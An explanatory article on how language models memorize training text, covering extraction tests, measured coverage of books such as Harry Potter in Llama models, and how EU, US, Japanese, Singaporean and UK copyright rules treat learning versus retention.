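# Measuring whether an AI model has learned from a work or memorized it, and what the law can rest on the answer

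## How a language model can learn from text and also store it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build it from an enormous collection of writing, including books, news articles, web pages and program code, much of it under copyright. The model learns grammar, facts and styles that belong to no single author. In some cases it also learns the wording of particular works closely enough to reproduce long passages, which researchers call memorization. The difference matters in law because several copyright rules let a developer's model learn patterns from protected works but do not let it keep or reproduce the works.

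### Tokens, weights and probabilities

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Fifty tokens of English come to roughly 37 words, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). The ratio varies with the material. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which used a mixture of books, web pages and program code, fifty tokens averaged only 25 words.

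The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which fix the strength of the connections in a network of simple calculating units. Given a stretch of text, the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. During training, software takes a passage from the collection, uses the model to predict each token from the tokens before it, and compares each prediction with the actual token. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual token more probable, and goes on to the next passage. This procedure does not distinguish between learning about English and learning about one book, since both raise the probability of the right token. After training, the model would work as before even if the developer deleted the whole collection.

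A user gives the model a prompt, which is the text to continue. The program picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the longer text through the network again. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same continuation every time. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated tries can give different continuations. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "once upon a". If the next token is "time" with a probability of 95%, greedy decoding always prints "time", but sampling occasionally prints something else, perhaps "midnight", which follows the same three words in the first line of Poe's "The Raven". A setting called temperature controls how often this happens.

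The same probabilities give a figure for a whole passage. If the passage consists of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_\ell$ and follows a prompt $p$, its generation probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_\ell \mid p)=\prod_{t=1}^{\ell} P(y_t \mid p,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and every earlier token of the passage. Anyone with access to these probabilities can compute the product without generating text, by feeding the prompt and the real passage into the model and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token of the passage.

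Small differences in token probability compound over a passage. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the passage has a probability of 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about 0.5%. At 0.99 per token, it has a probability of about 60%. Sampling would produce the first passage only about once in 200 tries, but greedy decoding would produce it every time, because no other token can be more likely than one with a probability of 0.9. If a passage has 49 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.4, and a different token has a probability of 0.5 at that position, sampling produces the passage about one time in four and greedy decoding never does. Two people who test identical weights can therefore report opposite results if one samples and the other uses greedy decoding.

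### Memorization, extraction and membership

A model has memorized a training passage when its weights encode information specific to that passage. Extraction is the exact or near-exact reproduction of a memorized passage in the model's output. Generalization is the use of patterns that many texts share, without having stored a particular text, to do things such as write a sensible reply to a new question. A *member* is a passage that was in the training data, and a *non-member* is one that was not. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that near-duplicates count as members, because a copy with slightly different punctuation exposes the model to the same content.

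A model can be trained on a passage without memorizing it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, on a collection of books that included *The Hunger Games* and *Killer Instinct*. Cooper and colleagues tested the model using a method calibrated on books from after the training period. They found evidence that it had memorized about half of *The Hunger Games*, but almost no evidence that it had memorized any of *Killer Instinct*.

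A model must memorize a text before anyone can extract it. If a user asks a chatbot to repeat a sentence, the words come from the prompt, so the result is not evidence of memorization. If a user supplies the opening of a news article and the model continues with several hundred words of the same article, the prompt cannot have supplied those words. They came from the weights, which were set during training. Cooper and Grimmelmann make this point against a common reading of the lawsuit that the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI had answered that the newspaper obtained its articles through misuse that was not typical of users. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that, with the right units of measurement, one could read a Times article off a toothpick. But the instructions for measuring the toothpick would carry all the information, so they could produce any text,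 whereas a model yields only some texts. OpenAI's argument is relevant to how often copies reach readers, but not to whether the weights contain them.

A failed extraction is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The passage may never have been in the training data, it may have left no lasting trace, or it may be stored in the weights but not brought out by the tester's prompt. Carlini and colleagues tested how much prompt length matters by giving a model with 6 billion weights the opening of training passages and checking whether it continued with the exact next 50 tokens. It did so for 33% of the passages when the prompt was 50 tokens long and for 65% when it was 450 tokens long. Part of the gain may not be memory, because a longer prompt makes any text somewhat easier to predict. Still, a tester who used only the short prompts would have missed about half of the passages that the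 long ones brought out.

OpenAI has claimed that its training methods taught the ChatGPT models to avoid memorization, but a team led by Google DeepMind recovered more than ten thousand training passages from ChatGPT 3.5. Cooper and Grimmelmann observe that those passages had been in the model all along. They know of no method that guarantees that a model has not memorized something in its training data, so the only way to be certain that it has not memorized a passage is to prove that the passage was never in that data.

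### Why models memorize

*FictionalQA* (2025) concludes from earlier experiments that repetition during training is the most widely corroborated cause of memorization. Each further copy of a passage pushes the weights towards the same continuation, and web collections contain many duplicates. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a single training set. Models trained on such data copied more than 1% of their unprompted output word for word. When the researchers removed the duplicates, memorized output fell tenfold and accuracy held steady or improved, so much of this memorization evidently had not helped the models.

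Models are far more likely to generate a passage that is repeated in their training data. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites an experiment in which models generated passages that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as passages that appeared once. Inexact copies also contribute to memorization. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work in which models pieced together a memorized text from partly overlapping versions.

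A model can still reproduce a passage that occurs only once in its training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined unprompted output from a model called Comma and selected the texts that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training data. In 40% of these texts, the first 50 tokens of the longest copied stretch occurred a hundred times or more in the training data, and in 18% they occurred exactly once. Passages that occur once far outnumber heavily repeated ones, so the risk for any single one of them could still be very small.

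A model's size also affects how much it memorizes. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, a tenfold increase in the number of weights raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. The tests deliberately over-represented repeated passages, so this figure describes a trend and not the memorized share of a whole training set. Larger models also predict text better in general, which could have produced the same increase. To check, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, a model of similar size from another family, trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, compared with 40% for the model trained on them. These models are small by today's standards, but *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a 2025 survey, also finds that memorization rises strongly with size.

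Neither cause explains why a good training procedure would not simply suppress memorization. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gave an influential theoretical answer for classifiers, which are programs that attach labels to things such as photographs. Suppose a training set of bird pictures contains a single picture of some rare species, and nothing in the other pictures helps to predict its label. Storing the label is useful if the picture represents a small group that will appear again, and useless if the picture is a one-off, but one example is not enough to tell which. When rare groups together make up a large part of the data, a program that does not store such examples loses accuracy across all of those groups.

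Feldman measures how much a program has memorized an example's label by comparing two training runs. The measure is the probability that the program gives that label after training on the full set, minus the probability that it does so after training without the example. In one worked case, 50,000 examples come from 50,000 groups, and each group's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their group. A program that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible program, which is around 15% in a comparable ten-label task.

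The argument is about labels, and a label carries far less information than a paragraph. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the argument extends to more typical datasets. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, bring the argument closer to language by treating a language model as a classifier whose labels are the possible next tokens. They ask how much information about the training examples a model needs in order to be accurate, beyond what it must retain about the underlying pattern. For simple clusters of data, the minimum is roughly proportional to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of measurements that describe each example and $n$ is the number of examples from the cluster. More examples of the same kind therefore reduce the need to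 memorize, although in practice repeating the same passage increases memorization. The theorem covers idealized data and does not show that a useful model must retain a page of a novel.

Experiments suggest that some memorization accompanies good learning. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on strings from two test languages, one much harder to predict than the other, and examined them at the point where they had learned each language best. The models had memorized nearly all the strings in the harder language and a sizable subset in the easier one, according to measures that account for how well a model could have predicted a string without memorizing it. A fixed cut-off on how well the model recalled a string gave almost the opposite result for the same models, with no memorization in the harder language and nearly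 total memorization in the easier one.

### An idiom, a quotation, a fact and a page

In the simplest case, a model that completes the phrase "once upon a time" has both stored four words in order and learned how stories begin. It learned both from thousands of texts, so the completion is not evidence about any particular one.

People quote Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" so often that a model may well have memorized it. Cooper and colleagues searched for prompts that would make the model Llama 2 13B produce the line, and succeeded. But the same search also worked for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. Producing the Gretzky line this way therefore could not show that the model had memorized it.

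The alphabetical list of the fifty US states is well over fifty tokens long, and a model that recites it has certainly stored the sequence. Storing the sequence is also what it means to know the list, and Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that a model that added "West Dakota" would be a worse model. Copyright does not protect the list, and it appears in so many places that even a long exact match can fail to show whose text the model has stored.

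The balance shifts toward memorization when a model reproduces a page of a novel. Cooper prints a passage of several paragraphs that Llama 3.1 70B generated, with only scattered differences from the text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. General skill in English could not by itself produce wording so long and so particular to one author. What the model has learned about English still accounts for much of the passage, because ordinary grammar makes many of the words likely. But it also needs memorized information from the book to match the text wherever another writer could have continued differently.

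For this reason, Cooper and Grimmelmann describe memorization as one extreme on a continuum of ways to learn, and regard any exact boundary as partly arbitrary. A court still has to decide whether a particular model learned from a particular work or memorized it. The question is which measurement, if any, separates the two well enough to support a legal finding.

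## Legal rules that allow learning but not copying

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to copy their works, subject to exceptions. Training a language model involves copying because the developer has to download each book or article, clean the file and split the text into tokens. If the model then memorizes the text, the finished weights may contain a further copy. The European Union, Japan and Singapore have statutory exceptions for computer analysis of protected works, while courts in the United States apply a general defence called fair use. Lawmakers wrote these rules before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and none of them explicitly mentions memorization.

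### Ideas and expression

Copyright protects an author's expression, but not the underlying facts or ideas. In the United States, section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes ideas, processes, concepts, principles and discoveries from protection. Anyone may write a novel about teenagers forced to fight to the death on television, but publishing chapters of *The Hunger Games* requires permission or an exception. Similarly, under a recital, or explanatory paragraph, of *Directive (EU) 2019/790*, anyone may analyse "mere facts or data" without permission from a copyright owner.

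Copyright's distinction between ideas and expression does not match the distinction between learning and memorizing. A test for word-for-word memorization can flag a model for memorizing text that anyone may copy, such as the list of US states. It can also miss copying that infringes, because a detailed plot or a fully developed character can count as protected expression, and a model's output can copy these from a novel without repeating any of its sentences.

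### The European Union

Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001), the starting point in EU law, gives authors broad control over reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part", whether temporary or permanent. On that wording, a copy does not have to be readable by a person, so model weights that encode a page of a novel could be a partial reproduction of the novel.

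Article 5(1) of the same directive exempts temporary copies if they are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technological process, serve only to enable a transmission or a lawful use, and have no independent economic significance. A developer might rely on this exemption for text held briefly in a computer's memory during training, but would have difficulty applying it to weights that the developer keeps for years and sells access to.

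The 2019 directive added two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 2(2) defines such mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, which "includes but is not limited to patterns, trends and correlations". Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research. They may keep their copies for research purposes, including to verify results, as long as they store them securely. Article 4 is open to everyone, including companies, and has stricter conditions:

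- The developer must have lawful access to the work. Access to material that the rightholder has put online for the public counts.
- The rightholder must not have expressly reserved the right to mine the work. For material online, the reservation has to be machine-readable, for example in a page's metadata or a website's terms.
- The developer may keep copies only for as long as the mining requires.

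Both exceptions are also subject to the three-step test, which Article 7(2) carries over from the 2001 directive. Under this test, an exception applies only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests.

Article 4 limits how long someone may keep the copies they make to mine a work, but not how long they may keep the information they draw from it. This distinction is hard to apply to a model that has memorized a text. Developers can argue that training is an automated technique for finding patterns and that the weights are the resulting information. Rightholders can answer that a model containing pages of a novel has kept part of the material along with the results of analysing it. The phrase "not limited to" helps developers, because it allows for information other than patterns.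 But the limit on keeping copies still applies, so a court that found a copy in the weights would have to decide whether the mining continues after training has ended.

Some scholars doubt that Article 4 covers training. Nicola Lucchi, in a 2025 study for the European Parliament, argued that training goes beyond the analytical techniques of traditional mining. The Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet ruled, but one of its advisers, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, considers training generally permissible under Article 4, according to the court's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

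Even on the reading most favourable to developers, the mining exception in Article 4 covers only the making of copies. Article 3 of the 2001 directive gives authors a separate right over communication of their works to the public. A company whose chatbot displays a memorized chapter to its users therefore cannot rely on the mining exception to defend that display.

### The United States

Once a rightholder has shown that the defendant copied protected expression, the defendant can argue that the copying was fair use. The court then weighs the four factors listed in section 107 of the Copyright Act.

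One factor is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Courts look at whether the copy serves a new purpose or the same one as the original. A developer that copies a novel to build a general writing tool has a better argument than one that copies it so that users can read it. Another factor is the nature of the work. Novels and poems generally receive stronger protection than factual writing. Courts also consider what share of the work the defendant used and how important that part was to the whole. The remaining factor is the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value.

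Section 107 does not distinguish between analysing a work and retaining it, so memorization has no fixed legal consequence there, but it can affect several of the fair use factors. It weakens the claim that the developer used a book only to learn general patterns, and it may allow the model to supply text that people would otherwise buy. The amount factor depends on which copy the court examines. The developer usually copied the entire book for training, the weights may contain a tenth of it, and a particular user may have seen one paragraph.

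Section 101 governs the separate question of whether a model's weights count as a copy. It defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A disk that stores a model's weights could therefore be a copy of a book if software can get the book's text back out. Extraction results are direct evidence of whether it can. The definition sets no limit on how much effort retrieval may take, so the parties can dispute whether a passage that appears once in a million tries counts as reproducible.

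### Japan and Singapore

Japan's exception depends on why someone uses a work. Article 30-4 of the *Copyright Act* (1970), translated by Japanese Law Translation, allows people to use a work in any way, to the extent necessary, when their purpose is not to enjoy "the thoughts or sentiments expressed in that work" or to let others enjoy them. Its listed examples include data analysis, such as extracting, comparing or statistically analyzing language from many works, and computer processing in which no human perceives what the work expresses. Japan introduced the article in 2018, and it also covers commercial data mining, as *The Flexible Copyright Exception for 'Non-Enjoyment' Purposes* explains.

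Article 30-4 has no opt-out, no requirement of lawful access and no time limit on keeping copies, so a developer whose model memorizes works by accident does not obviously lose the exception. If a developer trained a model on one novelist's books so that users could read passages from them, its purpose would be to let others enjoy the work, and the exception would not apply. The same measured amount of memorization could be lawful in one case and unlawful in another. Measurements can still be some evidence of purpose, because a developer that knows its model regularly outputs whole chapters will find it harder to maintain that it never meant anyone to read them. A proviso also excludes uses that would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, given the nature of the work and the circumstances of the use.

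Singapore's *Copyright Act 2021* (WIPO Lex, 2021) has an exception for "computational data analysis". Under section 243, this covers using a program to identify, extract and analyse information from a work. It also covers using the work as an example to improve how a program handles that type of information, such as training a program on images so that it can recognise images. Section 244 allows copying for these purposes if the developer has lawful access, does not use the copy for anything else, and does not supply it to others except to verify results or for collaborative research. The source must also not be an infringing copy, with exceptions that mainly protect developers who did not know that it was. Rightholders cannot opt out by contract, because section 187 makes such terms void.

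While the bill was before parliament in 2021, the minister responsible said that computational data analysis treats works as data points and does not use their expressive nature. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026) disagrees. An analysis of a novel records word choice, word order and grammar, which are how the author expresses ideas. It may be impossible to analyse a literary work without them, and section 243 does not limit the analysis to unprotected elements. In the Academy's view, the exception therefore covers the use of expression in training.

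The Academy's argument is persuasive about training itself, but it does not settle what happens if the model memorizes the text. Section 244(3) treats storing or retaining a copy as part of making it, so a developer may keep its training files. If a court decided that the weights also contain a copy, the limits on use and supply would matter. A company that let the public download the model would be supplying that copy to people who are neither verifying its results nor collaborating on research.

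The Academy advised that the law should not require technical safeguards against memorized output. It reasoned that rightholders can already sue over infringing output, and that new duties could burden small developers and would soon be out of date. It also suggested that developers may be able to rely on the exception when they compare a model's output with its training texts to reduce memorization. That would help with measurement, because testing a model against a book requires a copy of the book.

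### Proposals for change

The United Kingdom's copyright exception for computational analysis covers only non-commercial research. The UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* lists the four options on which the government consulted: doing nothing, strengthening copyright, a broad mining exception, and a mining exception with an opt-out for rightholders. The government originally preferred the opt-out. After the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out in March, the law firm Simmons & Simmons concluded in *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) that ministers had backed none of the four. Commercial developers still need a licence to copy protected works for training in the UK, so a rightholder can object to unlicensed training there without proving that the model memorized anything. If the developer trained the model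 abroad, however, UK law may not apply to the training, and the dispute may depend on whether the weights contain a copy.

In Singapore, the Academy recommended two amendments in January 2026. One would let a developer give copies to a contractor that does the analysis for it. The other would state in the main text of section 244 that access in breach of a contract is not lawful access, a point the act now makes only in an illustration about databases. Neither amendment would change how the law treats memorized text.

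In December 2025, a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on lawfully accessed works in return for royalties. Developers would pay whether or not a model had memorized a particular work. In the United States, senators introduced the TRAIN Act in July 2025. It would let rightholders subpoena a developer's training records if they believe in good faith that the developer used their works, which would make it easier to prove use without testing the model.

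### Five factual questions

For a given work and model, these rules raise five factual questions. Did the developer use the work? Do the weights retain it? Can the model output it in ordinary use? How much protected expression is involved? Does the output replace the original in the market? Evidence on one question may show little about the others.

A developer's use of a work can be enough to decide a case. If a publisher has validly reserved its rights under Article 4 of the 2019 directive, the exception does not cover the training copy, however little of the work the model memorized. For example, memorization tests found almost no trace of *Killer Instinct* in Llama 3.1 70B, but Meta's training records would show that the company used the book. Extracting a long, distinctive passage from a model shows that the training data contained it, but the passage may have come from a review or a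 fan site that quoted the book. Extraction also cannot show whether the developer bought the book or downloaded a pirated file, which matters wherever the law requires lawful access.

Retention concerns whether the model's weights hold the text, even if no user ever sees it. A tester can compute the probability that the model will generate a passage from a book, but a high probability may only mean that the wording is easy to predict. The tester can check this with a matched comparison, running the same test on comparable text that the model never saw. If the two texts are otherwise similar, much higher probabilities for the book are evidence of memorization.

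How often users receive memorized text depends on their prompts as well as on the model's weights. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of continuing the opening of a paragraph with the rest of it. If 10,000 people a day enter that opening, about 50 of them will receive the rest, but the same model will give it to no one if nobody enters the opening. To measure ordinary use, a tester therefore needs a realistic sample of prompts and should test the finished product, since a developer can block some output without changing the weights. An extraction experiment that feeds a model the exact opening of every paragraph in a book measures what the model has retained much better than it measures what users ordinarily receive.

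Researchers can partly measure how much protected expression a model has memorized by reporting coverage, the share of a work lying in passages that pass a memorization test. In a novel of 100,000 words, coverage of 5% is 5,000 words, which could be a complete chapter or 125 scattered fragments of 40 words each. A court could reasonably treat the two differently. Some of the words may also be stock phrases or quotations from older works that copyright no longer protects, so someone with legal training has to identify the protected parts before the percentage is of much use.

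Tests of a model help least in deciding whether its output replaces a work in the market. Readers are unlikely to stop buying a novel because a chatbot can reproduce a few of its pages, even exactly. But a chatbot that accurately reports the news in its own words may draw readers away from a newspaper without reproducing any of its sentences. If the chatbot takes only facts, the newspaper may lose money without any infringement. Courts need evidence about sales, licences and readers' behaviour, and a way to estimate what these would have been without the model.

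Different kinds of measurement therefore suit different rules:

| Rule | Question | Measurement that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 4: lawful access and reservation of rights; Singapore section 244: lawful access; UK: licence for commercial training | Did the developer use the work? | Training records; tests of whether a passage was in the training data; extraction of long, distinctive passages |
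| EU reproduction right and limit on keeping copies; US definition of a copy; Singapore's limits on use and supply | Do the weights retain it? | Generation probability, with a matched comparison |
| EU right of communication to the public; Japan's test of purpose; US purpose and character of the use | Can the model output it in ordinary use? | Frequency of reproduction over realistic prompts to the finished product |
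| Line between ideas and expression; EU reproduction "in part"; US amount used | How much protected expression is involved? | Length of matching passages and coverage, combined with a legal assessment of the matching text |
| US effect on the market; EU three-step test; Japan's proviso on unreasonable prejudice | Does the output replace the original? | Data on sales, licences and readership, with an estimate of what they would have been without the model |

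## Extraction tests and how much of a book they recover

Most of the evidence on whether a model retains a work comes from extraction tests, and their results depend heavily on how the test is set up. When researchers tested one model on Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved*, they could extract about an eighth of the book with shorter prompts and almost four fifths with longer ones.

### The 50-token test

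The standard test goes back to Lee and colleagues, who studied duplicated training text, and to Carlini and colleagues, who measured how memorization grows with model size. A tester takes 100 consecutive tokens of known training text and gives the model the first 50 as a prompt. The model then generates 50 more by greedy decoding. The passage counts as extracted only if all 50 match the original, so even a single different comma rules it out. Researchers call this *discoverable extraction*, and Google and Meta have reported results of this kind when releasing new models.

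The test suits models that only continue a text. A chatbot has been further trained to answer users, so if it is given half a paragraph of a novel, it might discuss the passage instead of continuing it. Researchers therefore usually test the model as it was before that training, and the results do not carry over directly to the finished product.

Testers typically draw passages at random from a whole dataset and report the percentage they extract. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated average extraction rates for Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. In each round they picked 4,000 books at random, took ten separate passages from each and tested all 40,000. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average, at only about 0.6%, even though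 the test was more sensitive than greedy decoding.

An average of 0.6% could mean that the model memorized a few sentences of every book, or that it memorized six books in every thousand in full and nothing of the others. Ten passages per book are also too few to reveal much about any one book. If a model had memorized 5% of a novel, ten random passages would all miss the memorized part about 60% of the time.

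Developers facing copyright suits have cited low averages to describe memorization as a rare bug. The averages may well be right, but an infringement claim concerns a particular work, and the same model that averaged 0.6% had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

### From a yes or no to a probability

The greedy test also records a failure for some passages that the model can regularly produce under sampling. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues proposed *probabilistic extraction*, which still uses a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation, but the tester computes the probability $p$ that the model generates the real continuation. Cooper and colleagues found computing $p$ faster than running the greedy test.

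The value of $p$ depends on the sampling settings. Both teams used top-k sampling, a common method, with $k$ set to 40. At each step the program keeps only the 40 most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If the book's actual token is missing from those 40 at any position, $p$ is zero, however well the model predicts the other 49 tokens.

A tester can convert $p$ into the number of attempts a user would need. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent attempts with the same prompt all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of getting the exact passage at least once is therefore

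$$1-(1-p)^n$$

To make that chance at least $c$, the user needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of seeing the passage at least once, and about 300 give a 95% chance. The greedy test may still record a failure, no matter how often the tester repeats it, because another word may be more likely than the book's at just one position.

The number of attempts needed rises quickly as $p$ falls. For a 95% chance of success, a user needs 29 attempts if $p$ is 10% and about 3,000 if $p$ is 0.1%. Cooper and colleagues tested a famous sentence from *The Great Gatsby* that begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy". Given the first part, Llama 1 30B had a 35% probability of completing it exactly, so seven attempts would be enough for a 95% chance.

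To count extracted passages, a researcher has to choose a minimum value of $p$. Cooper and colleagues chose 0.1%, which requires the 50 tokens to have an average probability of about 87%. They checked this threshold on books published after the models were trained, and only copyright notices and popular quotations passed. They describe the threshold as a conservative standard for scientific evidence of memorization, and accept that a court might want a different one.

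With a fixed threshold, probabilistic extraction can miss a passage that greedy decoding recovers, although the paper states that it never does. If each of the 50 real tokens is the model's first choice with a probability of 80%, greedy decoding prints the passage every time, but $p$ is only about 0.0014%, far below the 0.1% threshold. Each test can find passages that the other misses, so a tester who wants a full account should run both.

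### Two hundred books and fourteen models

To measure how much of a book a model had memorized, Cooper and colleagues ran the probabilistic test along the book's entire length. They took the first 100 tokens, computed $p$ for the second half of that passage, then moved forward ten characters and repeated this to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby*, with about 271,000 characters, yielded roughly 27,000 passages. They made the passages overlap because outsiders rarely know where the training software divided a book, and a passage that is hard to extract from one starting point may be easy to extract from another a few words away.

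From these results the researchers calculated coverage, using only the continuations and not the prompts:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{\text{number of characters in at least one continuation with } p\ge\tau}{\text{number of characters in the book}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the minimum probability a continuation needs to pass. A 50-token continuation is around 200 characters long, so most characters fall inside about twenty continuations and count as covered if any one of them passes. This makes the measure lenient, though each continuation must still match exactly.

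The revised version of the study covers 200 books from Books3. The researchers drew 100 at random and picked the rest themselves, including works by authors who were suing Meta, popular novels and some obscure academic titles. The share of heavily memorized books in this set is therefore not an estimate for Books3 as a whole. All 14 models were *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download their weights. Nine Llama models and Pythia were trained on Books3. The developers of three others, DeepSeek v1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, have not disclosed whether they used it. Microsoft's Phi 4 served as a comparison because its developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books.

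Most models had memorized very little of most books. Even in Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, coverage at the 0.1% threshold was below 2% for 126 of the 200 books. It was above 10% for 41 books and above 50% for 15. Some of those 15, such as *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, are in the public domain in the United States, but they also include four *Harry Potter* novels and *The Hobbit*. The following figures from Cooper and colleagues show the range, all at the 0.1% threshold:

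| Book | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 72B | DeepSeek v1 67B | Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 34.8% | 36.4% | 96.3% | 2.6% | 58.2% | 12.0% | 1.7% |
| *1984* | 67.3% | 71.2% | 81.2% | 16.2% | 30.6% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| *The Alchemist* | 11.9% | 10.8% | 49.1% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 2.8% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
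| *Beloved* | 1.9% | 3.6% | 12.5% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The figure for *1984* understates how much of the novel Llama 3.1 70B had memorized, because the Books3 file also contains an editor's foreword and an appendix that the model had not memorized. A small percentage can also overstate memorization of an author's work. For the play *M. Butterfly*, the researchers extracted little beyond the copyright notice, which is standard wording that the playwright didn't write.

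Training choices affect how much of a book can be extracted from a model. Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B are similar in size, come from the same company and had the same book collection in their training data, yet coverage of the first *Harry Potter* novel rose from 35% to 96%. Coverage also varies widely between companies. The researchers thought that the developers of Qwen and DeepSeek had very probably trained on the whole novel too, but coverage was 58% in one model and 12% in the other. A finding about one model is therefore poor evidence about another, even when both were trained on the same book.

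A book's popularity only roughly predicts how much of it a model has memorized. The researchers expected models to memorize more of well-known books because copies and quotations of them are common online, and this was true of many. But in Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was 71% for Samuel Beckett's *Waiting for Godot*, 10% for *The Da Vinci Code* and 6% for *Twilight*. Some of the memorized text probably came from quotations rather than the books themselves. The seven largest models had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain famous passages that the researchers found repeated across the web. Phi 4's small scores also plausibly come from such passages.

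Coverage falls as the minimum probability rises. For the first *Harry Potter* novel and Llama 3.1 70B, it was 96% at a threshold of 0.1%, 91% at 1%, 75% at 10% and 43% at 50%. Expert witnesses could truthfully tell a court that the model had memorized either 96% or 43% of the book, depending on the threshold they used. The 43% figure counts only text that a user who entered the right 50 tokens would receive at least half the time.

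Prompt length can affect measured coverage more than the threshold does. Lengthening the prompts from the standard 50 tokens to 800 raised coverage of *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B from 12.5% to nearly 80%. But coverage of Junot Díaz's *This Is How You Lose Her*, about 1% at the standard length, rose little, and parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* could not be extracted at any length tested. The researchers tried longer prompts on only four of the 200 books, partly because of the computing time. A run on Coates's book took about 13 hours with the longest prompts, compared with an hour and a half at the standard length. For the other 196 books, low coverage might mean that the model had memorized little or only that the prompts were too short.

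A conservative threshold can miss much of the text a model has memorized. For *The Hunger Games*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B was 14% at the 0.1% threshold, compared with about half in the later *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. Both figures are correct, but the first is a lower bound because the researchers preferred missing memorized passages to counting passages that the model had not memorized.

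Results can differ between books by the same author. In Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of Coates's books was 14% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 0.9% for the novel *The Water Dancer* and zero for the memoir *The Beautiful Struggle*. Cooper and colleagues argue that class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, are a poor way to bring claims about memorization because a court would need evidence for each book and each model. Mark Lemley, a law professor and co-author of the paper, has represented AI companies in copyright cases. The measurements support the paper's argument for claims that depend on what the weights contain, but not for claims about the copies made for training.

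### A whole novel from its first words

Even when coverage is high, a user may not be able to extract the whole book. To recover a novel in 50-token pieces, a person would need about half of it to use as prompts, and would often have to pick the right continuation from many wrong ones. Sampling is also unlikely to produce a long text without an error. A novel of 100,000 tokens contains 2,000 consecutive passages of 50 tokens. If the model had a 99% chance of getting each passage right, it would reproduce the whole novel without error only about twice in a billion tries.

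Cooper and colleagues therefore tried a different way of generating text, *beam search*. At each step, the program keeps several of the most probable partial continuations, extends each, and discards the least probable. It then outputs the most probable continuation it has found. Like greedy decoding, beam search gives the same result every time, but it can recover a passage even if the correct next word is not always the most probable one.

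The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the characters "Mr. and Mrs. D", which open the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Their program generated 50 tokens at a time and added them to the prompt. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, the program dropped the oldest part at each step, so the model was soon continuing only from text it had generated itself. The model tended to signal the end of the text when it finished a chapter, so the researchers made one adjustment, replacing that signal with the next chapter's heading.

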